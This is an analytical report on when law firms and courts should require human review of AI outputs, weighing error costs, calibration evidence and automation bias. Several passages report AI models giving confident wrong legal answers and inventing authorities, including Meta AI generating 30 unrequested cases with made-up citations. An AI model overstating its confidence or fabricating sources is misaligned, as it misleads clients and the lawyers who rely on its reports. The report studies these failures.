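# When Human Review of AI Output Should Be Mandatory in Legal Practice

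## When reviewing every output is worth its cost

Lawyers and courts use AI to research the law, draft documents, sort evidence and recommend decisions. Some of what it produces is wrong, such as a citation to a case that does not exist, so law firms and courts have to decide which outputs a person must check every time. A fixed checkpoint is a point in the work where a named person must review an AI output before anyone can use it, however confident the model is in its own answer. Every review costs money, but it saves money only when the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. Whether the checkpoint is worth its cost depends on four quantities: the true probability e that an output contains an error, the catch rate d (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects), the loss L if an error gets through, and the cost R of one review.

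If nobody reviews the output, the expected loss is e × L. If somebody does, the firm pays R for certain and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, which happens with probability e × (1 − d). Subtract the second total from the first, and review pays when

e × d × L > R

or, put another way, when the error probability exceeds R ÷ (d × L), the break-even error rate. Suppose a review costs $100, an escaped error costs $10,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The break-even rate is then 100 ÷ 8,000, or 1.25%. A firm whose outputs err more than once in 80 should review all of them. A firm whose outputs err less often loses money by doing so.

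*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives nearly the same derivation for figures that software reads from financial documents. A confidence threshold sends an output to a person only when the model's confidence falls below a set level. The paper concludes that no single threshold suits every field, because fields differ in what an error costs and in how well reviewers handle them.

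Reviewers sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones, which the calculation so far ignores. If a reviewer spoils a correct output with probability s, and the resulting error costs as much as any other, review is worth its cost only when e × d × L > R + (1 − e) × s × L. Spoiling one correct output in 200 raises the break-even error rate in the example from 1.25% to about 1.9%. The correction matters more as the stakes rise, because the expected loss from spoiling grows with L and the review fee does not. As L increases, the break-even rate falls toward s ÷ (d + s), about 0.6% in the example, but not below it.

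At least some reviewers roughly follow this arithmetic. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked AI-written drafts under a prompt that set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5% (27 ÷ 600). In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or everything, and it switched from nothing to everything near that rate. But the prompt gave the model the error rate, which a law firm has to find for itself.

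The answer also depends on whose losses go into L. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that skipped checks leave judges, clients and colleagues to correct or reject bad work. A firm that leaves out their losses sets its break-even rate too high. Sanctions put some of the loss back on the lawyer, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) credits them with keeping lawyers checking at all. A heavy workload discourages checking, and a fixed checkpoint takes the choice away from busy reviewers. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every minute of checking delays the tasks waiting behind it, so busy reviewers check more selectively and more drafts go out unread.

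### How much evidence it takes to skip a review

A perfectly calibrated model would make most fixed checkpoints unnecessary. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. With such a model, the firm in the example would have a person review only the outputs below 98.75% confidence and release the rest. But calibration can't be determined from the score alone. Someone has to check a random sample of outputs with a given score and count the errors.

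*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a quick way to interpret a sample with no errors. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3 ÷ n, provided n is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If outputs err independently with probability e, the chance of finding no error in n of them is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − e) is close to −e for small e, e is about 3 ÷ n. Any higher error rate would have produced an error-free sample less than one time in 20.

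To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.25% of its AI outputs contain errors, a firm needs to review about 240 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If one output contains an error, the required sample rises to about 380, which a busy practice can manage.

If an escaped error costs $1,000,000 and everything else stays the same, the break-even rate falls to one in 8,000 and the clean sample grows to about 24,000 outputs. At 100 such outputs a week, collecting it takes more than four and a half years. The sample sizes in both cases assume that the checkers miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of errors, the firm needs 300 clean outputs in the first case and 30,000 in the second.

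The main argument for fixed checkpoints is that a firm cannot verify a model's confidence when failures must be very rare. A model that reports 99.99% confidence may well be right 99.99% of the time. But to rely on that number, the firm needs to know that outputs with that score fail less than once in 8,000, and it could learn this only from a sample it cannot collect. Where no firm can gather that evidence, high confidence does not justify skipping review.

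Other fields also struggle to prove by testing that failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Kaur (2026) made similar calculations for tests of harmful AI behaviour in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts with no harmful output are enough to keep the risk of false certification below 5%. At a rate of one in 1,000, 520 such prompts barely distinguish the model from one that misbehaves half as often.

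Requiring 95% confidence is stricter than necessary for a firm that only wants to minimise its expected loss. Such a firm needs only its best estimate of e to be below the break-even rate. If it starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, its best estimate after n outputs with no errors is 1 ÷ (n + 2), so it needs about 8,000 error-free outputs instead of 24,000. That is still more than most firms will ever see of one kind of work.

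Nobody starts from complete ignorance, either. In the SystemSafety mailing list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor argues against Kalra and Paddock that nobody would develop a car without precautions that already support some confidence in it, and that safe driving then adds to that confidence. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. A vendor might pool checked outputs from hundreds of firms, or extrapolate from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to do the latter, using low failure probabilities measured on test queries to forecast the worst cases in real use. The figure of 24,000 also holds only if reviewers almost never spoil a correct output, which is a fair assumption when they look up a citation but doubtful when they rewrite an argument. If they spoil one in 200, about 470 clean outputs would be enough to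 decide whether to review every output, even at million-dollar stakes.

A firm that reviews every output collects its sample as a by-product, and could in principle stop reviewing once the sample was large enough. But the sample usually stops being relevant before then. When the vendor replaces the model, the old reviews are of a product the firm no longer uses. When lawyers give the model a new task, the old reviews are of different work, and a lack of errors in commercial leases is weak evidence about employment contracts. Kaur lists as one condition of any valid test that the inputs tested represent the inputs met in use.

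A change in the law does the most damage because it causes many errors at once. If a legislature shortens a filing period, a model that has computed thousands of dates correctly may get every date of that type wrong, with no drop in its confidence. The rule of three does not apply here because it assumes that outputs fail independently.

Fixed review catches few omissions if the reviewer only reads the output, however carefully, because nothing in a memo shows that it leaves out a controlling case. If reading catches one omission in 20, the break-even rate in the $10,000 example rises to 20%, and the review is mostly wasted. A better check is a search that the reviewer runs without starting from the AI's answer. If each search costs $500 and catches half of the omissions, it breaks even when 10% of outputs have a serious gap. People who check a sample only by reading the outputs will also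 miss the omissions and record the sample as clean.

### Reasons that do not depend on error rates

Even if the model almost never erred, there would still be a case for putting a person at some checkpoints, partly because someone has to answer for the result. A speaker at the American Bar Association's technology conference told lawyers who had filed an invented citation that "you can't blame anyone else", the ABA Journal reported. That responsibility alone supports requiring only a signature, because a lawyer could sign a document unread and accept the consequences. It supports requiring review if answering for a decision also includes giving reasons for it to the client, the court or the other side, since nobody can do that for a document they have not read.

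The remaining argument for reviewing every output concerns the person affected by the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites the legal scholar Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgment wherever a decision depends on ethics and context. It also cites Aziz Huq, who doubts that a general right to a human decision is wise. European Union data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face a decision with legal effects based solely on automated processing. The law lecturer Joshua Yuvaraj goes further in a talk summarised by Monash University's *CLARS Visiting Scholar Seminar*, arguing that administering the law is a relation between thinking people that automation cannot replace, however good it becomes.

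These arguments apply to sentencing, asylum and the removal of benefits, but hardly to checking whether a page number is right. They also require more than review, since a party with a claim to human judgment wants a person to decide the case and gains little from someone glancing at a machine's decision. Human judgment can also leave that party worse off. Green reports that American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and a defendant who is detained as a result may reasonably have preferred the algorithm's decision.

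Many of the legal experts interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) would not hand over final legal writing to AI even if it could draft well. One considered goal-setting, trade-offs and client priorities to be core legal work unsuited to automation. A few would let AI do anything, given oversight. Practitioners' views are some evidence of what clients expect, but weaker evidence of what lawyers owe them.

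### Objections and replies

Checking every output may cancel the benefit of using AI. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that each gain in efficiency brings a corresponding need for more verification, so the net value of AI to lawyers, efficiency gained less verification cost, is often negligible. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj adds that greater trust makes the problem worse because mistakes then cost clients more. In an example from Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an AI tool does ten hours of research and returns 25 citations, and a lawyer could spend eight hours or more confirming that each case exists and supports its proposition.

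*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique in the Canadian legal magazine *Slaw*, replies that lawyers already verify junior memos, expert reports and partners' drafts. If so, R should include only the extra checking that AI output requires. The critique adds that humans also make mistakes, that many litigators rely on cases they have not read, and that general-purpose chatbots are the wrong tool for research. It also faults Yuvaraj for relying on dated studies and having no time-and-motion data. A practising lawyer responds in the comments that searching for an invented case can take a long time because there is nothing to find, and that lawyers must also check for what the AI left out.

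Slaw is right about the missing data, which would settle much of the question. In the 25-citation example, AI saves time as long as each check averages under 24 minutes. At the 3 minutes that *Counting the Bandages* allows for a lookup, the whole job takes an hour and a quarter; at 19 minutes, it takes the feared eight hours. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes the general point that a tool is worth using even with full review if checking takes much less work than producing the output, as in pulling fields from documents, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Even if Yuvaraj is right about every task, it follows only that lawyers should do the work by hand, not that they may file AI output unchecked. The paradox is therefore an objection to using AI and does not weaken the case for checkpoints.

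Clients who cannot afford a lawyer have a stronger objection to mandatory review. Low-income Americans get inadequate or no legal help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A $100 review, which is a trivial expense for a company, may make an AI service unaffordable for a tenant facing eviction, whose alternative is usually no advice. Unreviewed advice is better than none if its expected benefit exceeds the expected harm from its errors, which can be true even at error rates no law firm would tolerate.

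Without required review, however, someone still has to check the output, and that work falls on the people least equipped to do it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts by Reddit users who had taken legal advice from AI. A minority compared answers across models or asked other users before acting, but most accounts mention no verification. Review is also not the only thing that keeps prices up. An essay in Lawfare points out that when discovery went digital, litigants used the cheaper technology to burden each other more. A sensible rule would apply to people who use AI on someone else's behalf, require review of the few outputs that can lose the case, such as a deadline, and allow services that review by sample, which a later section describes. A rule that forbade all unreviewed help should be rejected because it would leave some people worse off.

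Green argues that human oversight of government algorithms does not work. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it and found that they assume people have oversight abilities that the research does not support. People defer to wrong recommendations and override right ones, and training reduces automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking) without eliminating it. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Green's view, oversight also does harm by reassuring the public about tools that agencies should never have adopted. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) still relies on this critique in examining what assurance public services need. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias, but this does not solve the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe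 in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the bias arises among the organisations that use the systems, from causes that providers only partly control.

Green shows that we cannot simply assume a value for d in the decision rule. If d is close to zero, review seldom stops a wrong output, so no loss is large enough to make it worthwhile in practice, and a mandate produces only a ceremonial signature. Much of Green's evidence, though, concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a reviewer cannot verify on the day of the hearing, whereas a legal reviewer can look up whether a case exists in a database. The experiments on legal reviewers later in the report bear on how much that difference helps. Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to justify a tool and produce evidence that the oversight works, then win public approval, before using it.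 Firms and courts could adopt the evidence requirement fairly easily. Green's point about legitimacy applies even where outputs can be checked, because an excellent reviewer still cannot make an unjust use of a tool just.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human, such as a reviewer, absorbs the blame and so protects the system, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had misrecognised her and Uber's set-up had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, but the safety driver faced possible criminal charges. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a critical tank, but early headlines blamed human error.

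How far this applies to law depends on how much control the reviewer had. A lawyer who chose the tool, had the database open and skipped a three-minute lookup had a lot of control. An associate whom a partner has told to approve 400 documents by evening has very little, and a checkpoint that names the associate is a crumple zone in Elish's sense. The reply is to name a reviewer only if that person has time for the work, access to the sources and authority to reject output, and if whoever set the quota is also liable.

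The case for fixed checkpoints is weaker when the model is more accurate than its reviewer. Suppose the model errs 1% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of those errors but introduces errors into 2% of the correct outputs. Review then raises the error rate to about 2.5%, so it would not be worth doing even if it were free. Green, following the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, calls it an irony of automation that agencies adopt a system because it outperforms people and then ask the same people to oversee it.

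A clerk who could never write the brief can still discover that a cited case does not exist by checking a source that does not depend on the model, so overall accuracy is the wrong comparison for such tasks. Limiting reviewers to checks of this kind, and requiring a second look before they change anything, keeps s small. When reviewers must decide the question again without an outside source, a better model removes the expected-loss case for mandatory review, leaving only accountability and human judgment as reasons to require it.

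### Five tasks

The table applies the simple rule, which leaves out spoiling, to four common outputs. The inputs are illustrative guesses that a firm should replace with its own.

| Output | Review cost (R) | Loss (L) | Catch rate (d) | Break-even error rate | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | $500 | $500,000 | 80% | 0.125% | 2,400 |
| Limitation date | $50 | $200,000 | 90% | 0.028% | 10,800 |
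| Privilege decision, ordinary document | $2 | $500 | 60% | 0.67% | 450 |
| Internal summary | $50 | $2,000 | 50% | 5% | 60 |

The loss from a bad court filing varies widely. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* reports that the court fined defence counsel $5,000 in New York's first appellate decision on sanctions for misuse of generative AI. Smyth's *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* (2026) describes an Alabama family that lost its appeal in a trust dispute because of citations to cases that do not exist. If each of 25 citations in a filing has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, 22% of filings contain at least one bad citation. Even if the $5,000 fine is the whole loss, review breaks even when 12.5% of filings contain a bad citation, so reviewing every filing is worth its cost.

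A limitation date, the last day on which a client can bring a claim, takes little time to recompute, and a client who misses it can lose the claim. There is little risk that review will replace a correct date with a harmful wrong one, because when the reviewer's date differs from the model's, the firm can put the earlier one in the diary while it works out which is right. The reviewer should start from the facts and the current statute, since the most likely serious error is that the model overlooked a shorter deadline.

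Privilege decisions determine which documents a party may withhold from its opponent, mostly confidential exchanges with lawyers. There can be hundreds of thousands of these decisions, and for most of them a sample of a few hundred can justify skipping individual review, as it already does in document review. But disclosing a single memo about trial strategy might cost $500,000. For a memo like that, individual review breaks even at an error rate below one in 100,000, and showing that the model's error rate is that low would take an error-free sample of 450,000 documents. A person should therefore review the documents most likely to do such damage, such as everything to or from counsel, regardless of the model's confidence score.

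The table has no row for settlement offers because e and d cannot be given values for them. The parties never learn what a different offer would have brought, so there is no agreed way to score an offer as an error, and a larger sample would not change that. The money and the risk belong to the client, who is entitled to advice from someone able to explain the trade-off. A person should therefore make the decision, with the AI's figure as one input.

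Internal summaries are well suited to review by sample. By the table's figures, finding no errors in 60 summaries would justify using the rest without review, and the firm can reasonably repeat the check when the model changes. But if a lawyer copies a sentence from a summary into a brief, or relies on the summary to value a claim, an error can do as much harm as one in the filing or settlement itself, so the lawyer has to check the source.

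## Tests of whether a model's confidence tracks correctness in law

A confidence threshold saves money only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The few tests on legal questions suggest that scores partly track correctness but can be badly misleading when the right authority is missing or the law has changed. Most of these tests used cheap or older models.

### Where the scores come from

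A firm can get a confidence figure from a language model in three ways. It can ask the model to state one, such as "90%". It can read the token probabilities, which the model computes for each word or piece of a word as it writes. Or it can ask the same question ten times and count how many of the answers agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these figures are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

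Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used token probabilities, internal activations and repeated samples to estimate a model's confidence in the same reasoning, and the estimates often disagreed. One small DeepSeek model answered 76% of questions correctly on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, with average confidence between 67% and 75% depending on the method. On a set of very hard expert questions, its accuracy fell to 6%, but its average confidence stayed between 65% and 73%. These confidence figures describe steps in the reasoning, not final answers, so they do not measure calibration directly.

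Researchers usually grade confidence with one of two measures. For expected calibration error, they sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's stated probability that its answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

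Suppose tool A answers 20 questions. It gives ten answers 95% confidence, and nine of them are right. It gives the other ten 60% confidence, and five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10. Because the two groups are the same size, the expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, 0.075. For the Brier score, each right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 and the wrong one adds 0.9025, while each right answer at 60% adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 3.525, which divided by 20 answers gives a score of about 0.176.

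Tool B also gets 14 of 20 right but gives every answer 70% confidence. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its scores don't help in choosing which answers to check. This weakness shows up in its Brier score, which is 0.21, and in a third measure, AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.74 for tool A and 0.5 for tool B, which is no better than chance.

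A firm needs to know the error rate among the answers it would release unread, and none of these figures is quite that. For answers that tool A gives with 95% confidence, the rate is one in ten, eight times the 1.25% break-even rate for a $100 review and a $10,000 error. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

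### Tests outside law

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. One set, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from American life tables, so the researchers could change only the difficulty. On average, the models were 34.2% confident that a guess was within one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident that it was within 20 years, when the true probability was 92.0%.

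Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and find it in people too. It undermines review thresholds based on confidence, because confidence is most inflated on the questions that most need review. The models were also overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, though these puzzles test deduction from given rules, not knowledge of law. Models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

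ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The questions cover spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options, with 25% confidence each time, gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest at the time, did worst at 0.367.

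A good model can therefore report useful confidence. The best models even erred on the side of caution on questions like the one about a kiosk's colour, but those questions are obviously unanswerable. The wording of a legal question doesn't show whether the right case is among the search results.

### When the right authority is missing

In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Demir tested that situation in October of that year with the 5,314 test items of CaseHOLD, a larger set of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings (statements of what the cited court decided) the citing court gave for it. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case. Every item also got a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings", which was correct only in the altered items.

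Six of the ten models were generative, the type used in chatbots. The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. The company TypeSafe introduced the first of these, Jev, in September 2026.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
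| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
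| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items, where no holding was right. Accuracy on the original test did not reliably predict how often a model would do this. pplx-decider and Gemini tied on accuracy, but pplx-decider picked a holding 1.5 times as often on the altered items. Jev was the most cautious model, but it also abstained on a quarter of the items that did have a right answer.

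In the main test, the generative models gave only answers, not confidence scores. In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. When no holding was right, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average reported confidence of 0.91. GPT-6 Luna's expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items.

One likely cause is how developers grade models. Several groups, including Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point out that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

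Abstention does not always depend on the evidence supplied, either. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested older models on statutes. GPT-4o declined to answer 14.9% of questions when it had no statutes to work from and 13.4% when it had all the statutes it needed, so its refusals were a poor indication of whether authority was missing.

CaseHOLD may make generative models look worse than they would in a careful firm, because Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning settings and mostly used their makers' cheaper models. More reasoning may help, since GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. But *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites a test of 20 models, AbstentionBench, in which training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. The absence of the right authority in CaseHOLD is also artificial. In practice, the right authority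 may be missing because a court overruled it or because it comes from another jurisdiction, and Demir did not test those cases.

### What thresholds and second models can do

Demir's pilot offers some evidence for thresholds. Counting GPT-6 Luna's answers as abstentions when its stated confidence was below 0.90 reduced its wrong picks to about the level that Demir got by letting a decision model veto them. A good share of the wrong picks must therefore have scored under 0.90, so the scores were informative even though they were misleading at face value. But finding the right cut-off takes questions with known answers, and a firm would need such questions from its own kind of work.

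A second model can also filter answers. In a test on 3,720 items, Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person gets an item that did have a correct holding, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the cost of running Gemini.

Halving wrong citations with so little extra work is a good result, but it still leaves people a lot to review. The 12.7% excludes items flagged because the correct holding was missing, which a lawyer must also handle. Nearly a third of the items had no correct holding, so lawyers would have to review at least a third of the test set. Between 14% and 17% of the holdings that got past both models were still wrong. A tool used in practice would probably face missing authority less often and make fewer errors, but its error rate would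 have to be many times lower before a firm could file its citations without checking them.

Whether to use such a filter depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a wasted review. Demir calls this ratio k and scores each policy as

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

with the lowest score winning. At k = 1, Gemini alone scores 21.4 and the pair 22.1, so the filter is slightly worse. At k = 5, the scores are 95.0 and 59.7. The filter is the better choice as soon as a wrong citation costs about 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary review.

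The ratio k is the cost of an error divided by the cost of a review. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research and used 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. When k was 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. If a review costs $100 and an error costs $10,000, k is 100. The best threshold would then presumably send nearly everything to a person, which is almost the same as a fixed checkpoint.

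Better calibration alone would not change this. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that a firm could run on its own hardware, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025, lower than Jev's, so its confidence matched its accuracy on average. But its accuracy was only 64%, and it still picked a holding in 31% of the items that had no correct one.

A more targeted check can do well on a narrower problem. *Solving versus Verifying* used tax questions whose facts contradict each other. One call to the model solved the problem, and a separate call checked the facts for contradictions and could force an abstention. The combined system abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory questions and lost at most 5.1 points of accuracy on the sound ones. This works because the contradiction is in the question, but nothing in the question shows that a statute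 is missing.

### When the law has changed

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) wrote 60 short fact patterns on Indian contract law and put them to three consumer services in early 2026: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and the free version of Perplexity. Each service had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of its answers, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%.

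Those percentages are shares of all 60 answers. Confidence thresholds look worse when only the errors are counted. All 19 of Meta AI's errors came at confidence 9 or 10, as did nine of Perplexity's 14 and four of ChatGPT's seven. A rule that sent a lawyer only the answers below 9 would have caught none of Meta AI's errors, five of Perplexity's and three of ChatGPT's.

With only 60 cases, ChatGPT's true rate of high-confidence errors on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%, and Meta AI's from 21% to 44%. The prompt probably also raised the confidence scores, because it told each service to act as a senior jurist, equivalent to a justice of India's Supreme Court, and to give a definitive verdict. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

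Ten of the cases concern a 2018 amendment under which courts order a party to perform a contract as a rule, rather than at the judge's discretion. Across the three services, accuracy was 60% on these ten cases and 81% on the other 50, while average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4. The gap is consistent with changes in the law causing confident errors, but ten cases are few, and ChatGPT got only one more wrong here than on damages.

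In one test case, a buyer hires someone else after the seller's breach and sues for the cost without having given notice. The amended Act requires 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity invented a 7-day period. Another case depends on whether the amendment applies to older contracts. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that judgment in late 2024. Meta AI treated the point as settled, with a confidence of 10. The researchers wanted it to flag the uncertainty, but their prompt demanded a definitive verdict, which made it a poor test of whether a service would do so. After the last case, Meta AI generated 30 more, with invented authorities and high confidence scores.

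John and colleagues also surveyed a convenience sample of 380 Indian law students. Of these, 79% had come across an invented citation from an AI tool, 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI, and 53% cross-checked AI answers only sometimes. Students who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had come across none. The researchers suggest that people start checking after a bad experience, but it could just as well be that students who check more find more invented citations.

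A model can remain confident in a legal rule after the law changes because its confidence depends on how strongly the text it was trained on, or has retrieved, supports an answer. Decades of judgments apply the old rule and only a few apply the new one, so the old rule may still look well supported the day after its repeal. John and colleagues call this precedent overfitting, but acknowledge that they could not look inside the models to confirm it. Asking the model the same question ten times does not solve this, because all ten answers can draw on the same old judgments and agree on the repealed rule.

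Telling the model to prefer recent law does not solve the problem either. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used 312 questions on German statutes to study two opposite errors: applying a superseded rule after an amendment, and applying a new provision to facts that an older version governs. They tested a system that extracts the date of the facts and then filters out statute versions that were not in force on that date. They conclude that reliable answers require treating validity in time as a hard constraint. Such a filter does not depend on the confidence the model reports. Case law has the same problem. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), the best models reached only about 80% accuracy at identifying overruled precedents, and all did worse on older cases.

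Changes in the law also undermine the labelled data used to set a threshold, because a firm relying on old answers may be measuring agreement with outdated law. *NitiBench+* (2026) examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. It also rechecked an earlier benchmark by the same team, built on the statutes of 2024, and found 2.3% of its citations out of date after two years, including the minimum age for marriage. A tool that reproduced that benchmark's answers perfectly would exceed the 1.25% break-even rate on outdated citations alone.

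### Error rates in legal research tools

How much a legal tool needs a good confidence score depends on how often it is wrong, and legal tools have improved unevenly. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about federal court cases. A hallucination is AI output presented as fact that is invented or not supported by its source. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the chatbots' hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. In 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Demir reports that these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though vendors had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations.

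*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial products on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool said yes far too often, possibly in part because it accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. Lexis+ AI said no too often and found only 29% of the provisions that exist.

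Confidence scores do not help catch omissions. When asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Lexis+ AI left out Alabama, which may do so. A state missing from the list has no score, so no threshold can flag it for a lawyer to review.

Afane and colleagues also found mistakes in the answer key, which government attorneys had spent more than six months compiling. STARA, a research tool that some of the team helped build, scored 83% against the original key and 92% against the corrected one. The researchers corrected the key only where STARA had seemed wrong, so the commercial tools may deserve somewhat better scores too. Even expert labels contain errors, which makes it hard for a firm to set a threshold. If one error in 1,000 matters, the labels may be less accurate than the tool needs to be.

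It also matters whether a confidence score refers to a single claim or to the whole answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, split the answers of eight research-built systems into single claims. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that was unsupported or contradicted. One of the better systems, which used GPT-5, averaged about 18 claims per answer on European data protection law. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20% of its answers contained at least one such claim. A score of 98.5% could therefore be perfectly calibrated for each claim and still mislead a lawyer who took it to cover the whole memo. The systems also hallucinated often on questions with a false legal premise, which clients commonly ask.

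### Stronger models

The tests above mostly leave out the best models. GPT-5.2 is several versions old, Demir chose low-cost models, and the models in LifeEval are from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, are now available, but nobody appears to have published a test of their calibration on legal questions.

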